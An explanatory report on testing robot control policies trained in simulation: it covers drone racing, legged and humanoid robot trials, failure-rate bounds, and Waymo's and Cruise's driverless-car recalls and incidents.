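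Neither controller is safe near a cliff. The one without a map will walk off an edge if someone commands it to. The one with a map has no data on the ground beyond an edge, treats it as continuous, and may step off. Both can still have a record without falls because a person or a separate navigation program chose where the robots walked, so the record reflects those choices as well as the policy.

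### A drone corrected with 50 seconds of flight

Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, reached the level of human champions with very little real data. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, first trained its policy in simulation for 50 minutes without randomizing the drone's physics. They then flew the drone three times on the real track, for about 50 seconds in total, while external cameras recorded its true position. They used these recordings to build one model of the errors in the drone's estimates of its own position, speed and orientation, and another of the difference between its real and simulated accelerations. They added both models to the simulator and continued training the policy there.

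Kaufmann and colleagues tested the value of this correction in simulations with realistic sensor errors or aerodynamics. Swift completed the track, but three rival methods without the real data, including one with domain randomization, couldn't finish a single lap. The rivals improved when they also received the model of the sensor errors, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

Swift won 15 of 25 real races against three human champions. It lost eight races (32% of the total) because of collisions, four with the opponent and four with a gate, and the other two because it was slower. This is a good record in a sport that rewards risk, but a delivery drone that crashed that often would be useless.

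A more cautious policy would probably have hit fewer gates, because flying through the middle of a gate is slower but safer than passing close to its edge. It would have done little to prevent the collisions with opponents, because Swift received no information about the other drone's position. Swift also aimed for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind, while the human pilots could slow down when they had a clear lead.

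### Humanoids in 2025 and 2026

Many of the latest trials involve humanoids, which are harder to balance than four-legged robots. *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026) reports a zero-shot test on the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. Using only its own depth camera and body sensors, the robot succeeded in 37 of 40 trials: all ten on stepping stones, and nine of ten each on stairs, gaps and balance beams. The real course had four steps and the simulated ones had three to five, so the test stayed within the training conditions in at least this respect. The researchers didn't test stones of different heights, rough outdoor ground or other robots.

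Two policies that perform equally well in simulation can differ on real stairs. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) trained one humanoid policy with a penalty for stepping on the edges of stairs and another without it. Both climbed the simulated stairs every time. On real stairs, the policy with the penalty succeeded in ten out of ten trials and the other in eight. In one fall, the robot slipped after stepping on a stair edge.

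Two failures are weak evidence, because if two of the twenty climbs would have failed whichever policy was in control, there is a 24% chance that both would have been climbs without the penalty. But the policies had already differed in simulation in where the feet landed. The landing area score (higher is better) was 0.77 with the penalty and 0.68 without it. Engineers who checked only whether the robot reached the top would have missed this warning.

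The same paper describes a four-minute "long-duration test" in which the robot walked over several staircases and flat ground without falling.

Simulated tests of humanoids are usually much larger than tests on real robots. In *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026), a simulated robot fell 21 times in 1,024 runs of 30 seconds each, or about once every 24 minutes. One figure shows the real G1 walking, turning and side-stepping in a single continuous run. At the simulated rate, a 30-second run has a 98% chance of containing no fall, so a robot that would fall about twenty times in an eight-hour day could easily produce a faultless video of that length. Such a video is even weaker evidence of reliability because researchers choose which runs to show.

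Some groups now train robots to get up after a fall. In *UniReLo* (2026), a recovery counts as successful only if the robot stands up, resumes walking as commanded and avoids a second fall. A test that only measured height would have counted some failures on the real G1 as successes, because the robot rose to its full height but with its feet so badly placed that it couldn't resume walking.

Because a robot that gets up has still fallen, *ReLoco* (2026) separates the outcomes of its hardware trials into continued walking, recovery followed by a return to the task, and protection events. A plain success rate could combine the first two, but the difference between them would matter a great deal to a bystander. The robot in the trials, the Tiangong 3.0, weighs 64.5 kg, so a fall that lowers its centre of mass by 0.8 m releases about 500 joules, as much as a 5 kg weight falling 10 m.

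*SafeFall* (2025) assumes that robots will fall and tries to limit the damage. When it predicts that a fall is inevitable, a protective policy replaces the normal one and makes the robot fall in a less harmful way. This is a kind of shield that acts too late to prevent the failure. It protects the robot, which can still hurt someone it lands on. The researchers also expect such protection to let others try more aggressive control, which could lead to more falls.

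### How the new results compare with the old ones

The last column of this table gives the 95% upper bound on each failure rate, assuming independent trials and a constant rate.

| Robot | Real test | Failures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hand, 2019 | 10 full cube sequences | 8 | 96% |
| ANYmal without a map, 2020 | 4 one-hour missions | 0 | one every 80 minutes |
| ANYmal with a map, 2022 | 3.9 km (hike and underground contest) | 0 | one every 1.3 km |
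| Swift, 2023 | 25 races | 8 losses through collisions | 50% |
| Humanoid with edge penalty, 2026 | 10 climbs on stairs | 0 | 26% |
| G1 on stones, stairs, gaps and beams, 2026 | 40 crossings | 3 | 18% |

The table can't be used to rank the robots because their tasks are too different. Crossing a balance beam on two legs is harder than walking along a path on four, so the newest systems are clearly ahead in task difficulty. But the evidence that they are reliable is no stronger than it was for earlier systems. OpenAI ran ten real trials per policy in 2019, the ETH group ran ten per step height, and the 2026 humanoid tests had ten per type of terrain. One of the larger recent counts is from 2025, when As and colleagues ran 50 trials on a Go1 without a fall. ANYmal's hours of walking in 2020 and 2022 are still better evidence of endurance than a four-minute humanoid test.

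Failure rates from months of routine work are hard to find for any of these machines. Researchers also have little reason to measure very low rates, because a failure usually means a dropped cube or a repair. An 18% failure rate is tolerable in a laboratory, but a machine that works among people needs a rate hundreds or thousands of times lower, and ten or forty trials are too few to confirm a rate that low.

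### Success with an invalid safety assumption

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects over many steps, warns that a policy that "transfers task success may still transfer an invalid safety assumption". For example, a robot may put an object in the right place but press too hard, or avoid collisions but leave itself too little room to recover from a mistake. It may also finish the job even though its safety monitor intervenes too late.

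Suppose a robot sets down a cup and pushes 2 mm further than necessary. If the simulated table resists with 5 newtons per millimetre, the force is 10 N. If the real table is stiffer, at 20 newtons per millimetre, the force is 40 N. The cup ends up in the same place, so the robot passes a test of placement both times. CompliantVLA-adaptor, one of the systems in the survey, sets a limit of 30 N and counts a trial as a failure if the force exceeds it for three steps in a row. By that rule, the robot could pass in simulation and fail in reality.

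Delay can have the same effect on a monitor. Suppose a robot's hand moves at 0.5 m/s, and the monitor stops it 20 milliseconds after contact in simulation but 120 milliseconds after contact on the real machine. The simulated hand travels another 1 cm and the real one 6 cm, which could be enough to crush a finger. If the hand rarely touches anything unexpected, the success rate will hardly change.

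Kim and colleagues point out that the main benchmarks for long tasks, such as CALVIN, LIBERO and FurnitureBench, score how much of the task a robot completes. A robot can therefore get full marks despite several near misses, but fail if it detects a danger and stops safely. If 18 of 20 trials succeed but 5 of those 18 break the force limit, the success rate is 90% and the rate of safe success is 65%. They raise the argument about invalid assumptions as a warning in a discussion of future research, and don't estimate how often this happens.

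*Humanoid Factors* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a humanoid had to point at targets. The researchers compared its movements with Fitts' law, which relates the time people take to reach a target to its distance and size. The policy succeeded in simulation, but the real robot approached the targets without reliably stopping at them. The worst failures came at the limits of its reach. According to the paper, a test of task completion alone would have missed these problems. The experiment used one robot, one operator and one task, and the robot couldn't correct its movements along the way, so the experiment doesn't establish what caused the failures.

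### Which failures caution could have prevented

Conservative training helps most when engineers know which behaviour is risky, even if they can't model exactly what goes wrong. For example, the penalty for stepping on stair edges trains a robot to keep its feet away from them, so it doesn't need an accurate model of how feet slip there. Similarly, training with a strict force limit and a wide range of table stiffness would have made the robot with the cup press more gently.

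Other contact errors need a better simulator. Miki and colleagues first built their simulated stairs from a height map, which made the vertical faces slope slightly. The policy exploited the slope and did badly on real stairs, so they rebuilt the simulated ones from boxes. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes early experiments with a research robot in which policies also exploited simulator errors. Extra caution would not reliably have prevented this, because nothing about the behaviour looked dangerous in simulation.

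Engineers can prepare a policy for bad sensor readings if they know what to expect. ANYmal had practised with useless maps, and OpenAI trained its robotic hand's vision network on randomized images. The randomization cut the network's real-world error in the cube's orientation from 129° to about 8°, while its error in simulation rose from 4° to about 7°. Swift's vision system, by contrast, relies on the track looking as it did in training, and a change in the lighting can make it fail. Slower flight would make the resulting crash milder, but a drone that has lost track of the gates can't keep a safe distance from them.

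Caution only partly addresses wear. The Open Ant wore holes in its feet while learning on real hardware, and Aljalbout and colleagues list drifting performance and unexpected vibrations as typical signs of such changes. A gentle policy puts less stress on the parts and can tolerate more wear, but someone still has to inspect them. ANYmal's hike counts as free of failures because a person was there to reattach its loose shoe. The same problem could have ended a mission in a collapsed building.

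A late response is hard to identify as the cause of a failure because on video it can look like poor balance or poor aim. *The Open Ant* adds that common software interfaces for training don't specify timing. Caution works well even when the delay hasn't been diagnosed, because a robot moving at half the speed travels half as far during the delay.

Outside the randomization range, the result depends on whether the policy has any sign of the danger. Swift had no sign of its opponent, but ANYmal's map has a gap behind a cliff edge. Miki and colleagues suggest that a future policy could respond to such uncertainty by probing the ground with a foot. That policy would be usefully conservative, since it would slow down only where it lacked information.

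The safety method itself can also cause a failure. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) describes a humanoid trained to dance. Some policies that were excellent in simulation made the real robot tremble, veer and fall. The neural network was correct, but the exported file also contained settings for the robot's own software, and the training program had written some of them incorrectly because it was randomizing physical parameters. For instance, if training varies a motor setting between 80% and 120% of its normal value, the file might contain 83% in one export and 117% in the next. The file loaded without an error message, and each new export made the robot unstable in a different way.

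No cost limit or pessimism penalty would have prevented those falls, because the robot was no longer running the system the engineers had tested. Engineers can catch this error by comparing every setting in the exported file with its intended value before the robot moves, and by running their final simulated tests on that file instead of on the policy inside the training program.

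## What driverless cars show about the failures that remain

Unlike most of these robots, driverless taxis have a long record of routine work among the public. Alphabet's Waymo operates in 15 US cities (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The company said it made over half a million trips a week (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads*, 2026).

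Waymo's software learns from recorded driving as well as simulation, and engineers write some of its rules by hand. The failures below are therefore weak evidence about policies trained only in simulation, such as Gigaflow's, which learned by driving among copies of itself. They are better evidence about the rest of the pipeline, because they happened even though Waymo tests in simulation, adds new places gradually and monitors its cars on the road.

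### How Waymo tests and releases software

To prepare for freeway driving, Waymo kept the software and sensors it used in cities and added tests on closed courses and in simulation, according to CBT News' *Waymo launches first U.S. driverless freeway rides in major cities*. Paoletto describes a similar process for new cities, with closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads.

Waymo gives more detail in the reports that it has to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, when it recalls its software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, follows one faulty release from start to finish:

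1. Waymo dated the release 20 August 2025 and had sent it to most of the fleet by mid-September.
2. On 22 September, its monitoring picked up a car that slowed for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.
3. In October, engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent, traced the cause and wrote a correction.
4. On 30 October, an internal safety committee decided to send out the correction without waiting for the next regular release.
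5. After validating it, Waymo updated the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November.

This took 56 days from the first known event to the last updated car. The process resembles the cycle in which engineers freeze a policy, test a successor and replace the old policy with it, except that the faulty version had also passed the tests before its release.

### The same test in simulation and on a track

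The most direct way to check simulated results is to run the same situation in simulation and in reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a car that turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They built a detailed simulated copy of a Californian test track from laser scans and photographs. In the simulator, they varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they paused. A test counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other. This margin was small, because the car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre.

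About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on a test track, with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorized platform.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was useful for finding dangerous tests. Setting up the track took about eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes, so the researchers could not have tried 1,294 cases on the track. One of the five unsafe runs ended with the car hitting the dummy.

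The simulator was less reliable as evidence of safety. Of the 15 runs that should have been safe, 14 (93.3%) were. In the other, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. One failure in 15 runs gives a 95% upper bound of 28% on the failure rate, and the runs repeated only five cases.

Even if only a small share of the cases that pass in simulation are unsafe in reality, they can outnumber the failures the simulator finds. If 2% of cases look unsafe in simulation and 62.5% of those are unsafe in reality, while 6.7% of the cases that look safe are also unsafe, then 84% of real failures would come from cases that passed in simulation. The true share in this experiment was probably lower, because the researchers deliberately picked many of their safe cases from the edge of the dangerous region.

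The same simulated case also gave very different results on the track, where the smallest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five runs. Some of this variation came from the equipment, since a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Fremont and colleagues then reran the simulation with the timings recorded on the track. At the worst moment, the simulated and real paths still differed by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, which was too much for any mathematical guarantee to carry over to the real car. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight slope.

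Most of the dangerous behaviour came from the driving software, which was the same in simulation and in the real world. In four of the six unsafe runs, it kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, and in the other it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The software was Apollo 3.5, a free package from January 2019, so these results don't show how well current cars drive. They do show that a simulator can be good at exposing faults and still give too little assurance when it finds none.

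### The crash record

Waymo says its cars are much safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times reports the company's claim that, over 170 million fully autonomous miles (274 million km), they were 13 times safer in crashes involving pedestrians, which would be a reduction of about 92%. The company puts the reduction in serious crashes of all kinds at 95%, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. An earlier comparison by Waymo's researchers, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and also found about 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians.

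Outside experts checked the method in peer review, but the company made the comparison and chose how to adjust the human figures for the places where its cars drive. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports, from the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, while the rate per million miles fell. The falling rate supports the claim that the cars are improving, but it does not compare them with human drivers.

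A distance of 170 million miles is long enough to compare injuries but too short to compare deaths, because human drivers would cause fewer than two deaths over that distance. Most of those miles were also driven on city streets, since Waymo only opened freeways to passengers in 2025. A low crash rate in cities is weak evidence about how a car behaves at a closed freeway lane.

Like a cost function that counts only collisions, a crash record also leaves out dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. Waymo reported no collisions from its cars' illegal passes of school buses. But if one such pass in a thousand injured a child, 25 passes would have a 98% chance of injuring no one. Regulators and school districts counted the illegal passes separately, and most of the remaining failures show up in their counts.

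### Five recalls in twelve months

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo recalled the software of essentially its whole driverless fleet five times.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded road but did not stop | No driving where floods are likely, with a final fix to follow |
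| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | Software update |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, with a fix to follow |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove on after a police officer had signalled to stop | Software update |

The vehicle counts include all cars that ran the software, whether or not they failed. Some outlets gave a total of 3,871 for the two November recalls. The Machine Record, a register of incidents involving machines, lists one early press report with that number, which is the same as the count in June's recall. Rivers draws on the recall documents and gives 4,488 for each November recall, so 3,871 was probably carried over from June.

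In its reports on the school buses, the flood and the construction zones, Waymo blames wrong priorities, recognition failures and a change in how the software predicts other road users. It never blames a simulator. The failures show that Waymo's testing as a whole missed something, but not which part was at fault.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down, but some then set off again too early.

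Two parts of the software combined to cause this. A feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles had been there for some time without causing this problem. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, when the car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as being in the bus's way, and the older feature then made it drive on. Testing either part alone could easily have missed the fault.

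NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 in response to media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo later listed 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

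Waymo's November 2025 update did not end the problem. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 along with similar ones. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. NHTSA had found that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

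Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but this does not show that the fix failed completely, because the period after it was much longer. About 63 days passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the update, and 354 days between the update and the new inquiry. If incidents had continued at a constant rate, 85% of them would have come after the fix. If only 51% did, the daily rate fell by about 81%. If 90% did, it rose by 60%. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total count is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth. Fleet growth would also have raised the later count, and NHTSA may not have counted both periods equally thoroughly.

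The failure continued after Waymo had identified a cause, corrected it and validated the correction. Either the correction was incomplete or something else was also causing the cars to pass buses. The new inquiry is meant to determine which.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The Los Angeles Times reports that this happened in San Antonio during severe weather.

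The car detected the danger and slowed down, but the safe action was to stop or avoid that road. Slowing down is a good response to most road hazards, but a car can lose contact with the road at any speed if the water is deep enough. A pessimism penalty that only made the policy drive more slowly would have had the same weakness.

### Closed freeway lanes

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times in the spring of 2026. Six of the entries happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones into lanes where work was going on.

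Waymo says the behaviour occurred because the software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, as with the school buses, one precaution overrode another, and the car tried to avoid other hazards by entering a place where people may be working on foot.

The 13 entries took place on only three days. Human drivers make their mistakes more or less independently, but every Waymo car on the same release has the same policy, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next five can too. The usual calculations are too optimistic here because they assume independent trials. A fleet may drive for weeks without a failure and then have seven in a day. If a hundred cars pass the same closure correctly, that is closer to one successful test than to a hundred.

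These failures can frighten passengers even without a collision. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, who was riding with his fiancée in May when their car drove through a construction zone with police behind it. He said the car sped up and that he thought they were going to die.

Waymo stopped freeway driving, began updating its software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The new version was better at recognizing construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in one. This caution is useful because it applies exactly when the software's detection is uncertain. Halving a car's speed from 105 km/h cuts the distance it needs to stop on a dry road from 48 m to 12 m.

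The update did not prevent further incidents. Rivers reports that the November recall covers eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one November incident, three cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder of Interstate 280 to try to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding up traffic. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

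California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo from all the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News, the DMV stressed that the new incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. A month or two of clean driving after an update would have been falsely reassuring.

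### An officer hidden from view

The other November recall stems from a crash on 8 May 2026. According to Waymo's account, summarized in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, police were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A federal crash report republished by Platform Aeronaut, *NHTSA SGO crash report*, probably describes the same crash. The crash in that report happened in Austin at 8 mph (13 km/h) and damaged property, with no reported injuries.

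An instruction to stop still applies after the person who gave it disappears behind a lorry. A policy without memory cannot follow this rule, however accurate its perception is.

Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That was six months after the crash. Simulation is very good at preventing repeats of an accident once somebody has understood it. Now that engineers know about the hidden officer, they can simulate the situation thousands of times, with the officer out of sight for one second or for thirty. They can also simulate the chains and gates that Waymo's cars ran into before an earlier recall, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* describes.

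### When stopping does harm

The natural fallback for a cautious driverless car is to stop, either in place or after pulling over. This is usually right, but it can block an ambulance, strand a passenger or, in the worst case, injure someone.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many of the city's traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go. Waymo had added this check as a precaution in the early days of the service, and during the power cut the requests came in faster than people could answer them. The waiting cars added to the congestion.

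Such a precaution can fail when many cars ask for help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each meet a dark traffic light every ten minutes and ask for help 5% of the time. They make five requests a minute. If four workers each need a minute per request, one more car is left waiting every minute, and after an hour 60 are waiting. On an ordinary day, when dark traffic lights are rare and local, one worker could handle all the requests. Testing one car at a time, in simulation or on the road, would never reveal the problem, because each car behaves correctly on its own. CBS News also mentions disruptions to traffic during the city's Fourth of July fireworks.

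The most serious case involved Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 6 m. Cruise later told NHTSA that its software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car.

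After a minor knock to the side, pulling over is sensible because it gets the car out of traffic. The safety feature worked as designed, but it acted on a false description of the situation. A backup that relies on the same perception as the rest of the car will make the same mistake, just as a shield can share the errors of the simulator it is based on.

A little doubt should have been enough to keep the car where it was. Suppose that staying in the lane after a collision has an expected harm of 1, because another car might hit it, and that dragging a person has a harm of 1,000. If there is a 1% chance that someone is under the car, pulling over has an expected harm of 10. Staying put is better whenever that chance is above one in a thousand. No fixed rule such as "always pull over" or "never move" is right both when someone is under the car and when no one is, so the car has to estimate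 its uncertainty about what it hit.

A paper by the California State Assembly records that Cruise lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. The school bus failures caused the opposite kind of harm. Waymo had given its cars a feature to keep them from blocking buses, because a car that stops too readily is a nuisance and sometimes a danger, and that feature made them drive on when they should have waited. Engineers who make a policy more or less willing to stop trade one kind of harm for another, so the cost function has to include both before anyone can say which policy is the conservative one.

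### Narrowing where the cars may drive

When a fleet has a problem that its engineers cannot fix at once, the company usually narrows the operational design domain. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude times and places with a high risk of floods on faster roads. It restricted freeway driving in April, stopped it in May, and stopped it again in November. The November stop covered every market, although the DMV's order applied only to California, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

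The main advantage of restricting where and when the cars drive is speed. Engineers needed weeks to find and correct the fault with the school buses, but a company can close a road to its cars within hours, without understanding why they fail there. Restrictions also do not depend on the policy's judgment, since a car kept in the depot during a storm never has to judge whether a road is flooded.

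This works only if someone can predict where the hazard will be. Planned roadworks have dates and locations, so Waymo could respond to the Phoenix incidents with better information about closures. A month later, its cars drove between cones in the Bay Area. Floods are harder to predict. CBS News reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets, although the first restrictions had been in force since 20 April. A police officer can start directing traffic at any junction, so the only way to avoid that situation is to stop driving altogether.

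School buses would have been easier to avoid, because they run at known hours. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while the buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo would have lost a few hours of service on school days, but its cars would have avoided most encounters with school buses in Austin while engineers were still working out what was wrong.

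Closing one kind of road also sends the cars onto others. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* mentions only that trips may take longer, but the risk changes too. Suppose a trip covers 20 km by freeway, with 0.1 injury crashes per million km, or 16 km on city streets, with 0.4. A million trips would lead to 2 injury crashes by freeway and 6.4 on city streets. These rates are invented, and a freeway crash is likely to be worse. Still, a company that leaves the freeways removes a failure that it knows about and does not yet control, but does not necessarily make its service safer overall.

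Restrictions also stop the cars from gathering experience of the situation engineers need to understand. California's ban covers driverless testing as well as passenger service, so Waymo said it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

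Counting closures is a better way to test how a driverless car handles closed freeway lanes than counting miles, because most freeway miles contain no closed lanes. If a car handled 300 independent closures without a mistake, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 1% per closure. If a test car met one closure every 2,000 miles, this would take 600,000 miles. That is a lot for one company's safety drivers, but feasible. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) reports a total of more than 9 million miles in a year for all companies with test permits. Engineers could shorten the testing by staging closures on a private track, provided that they vary the cones, signs and lighting as much as real road crews do.

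A failure rate of 1% might still be too high. If the fleet met 500 closures a day, its cars would enter five of them a day, where people are at work. That would be 210 entries in six weeks, compared with the eleven that led to the recall.
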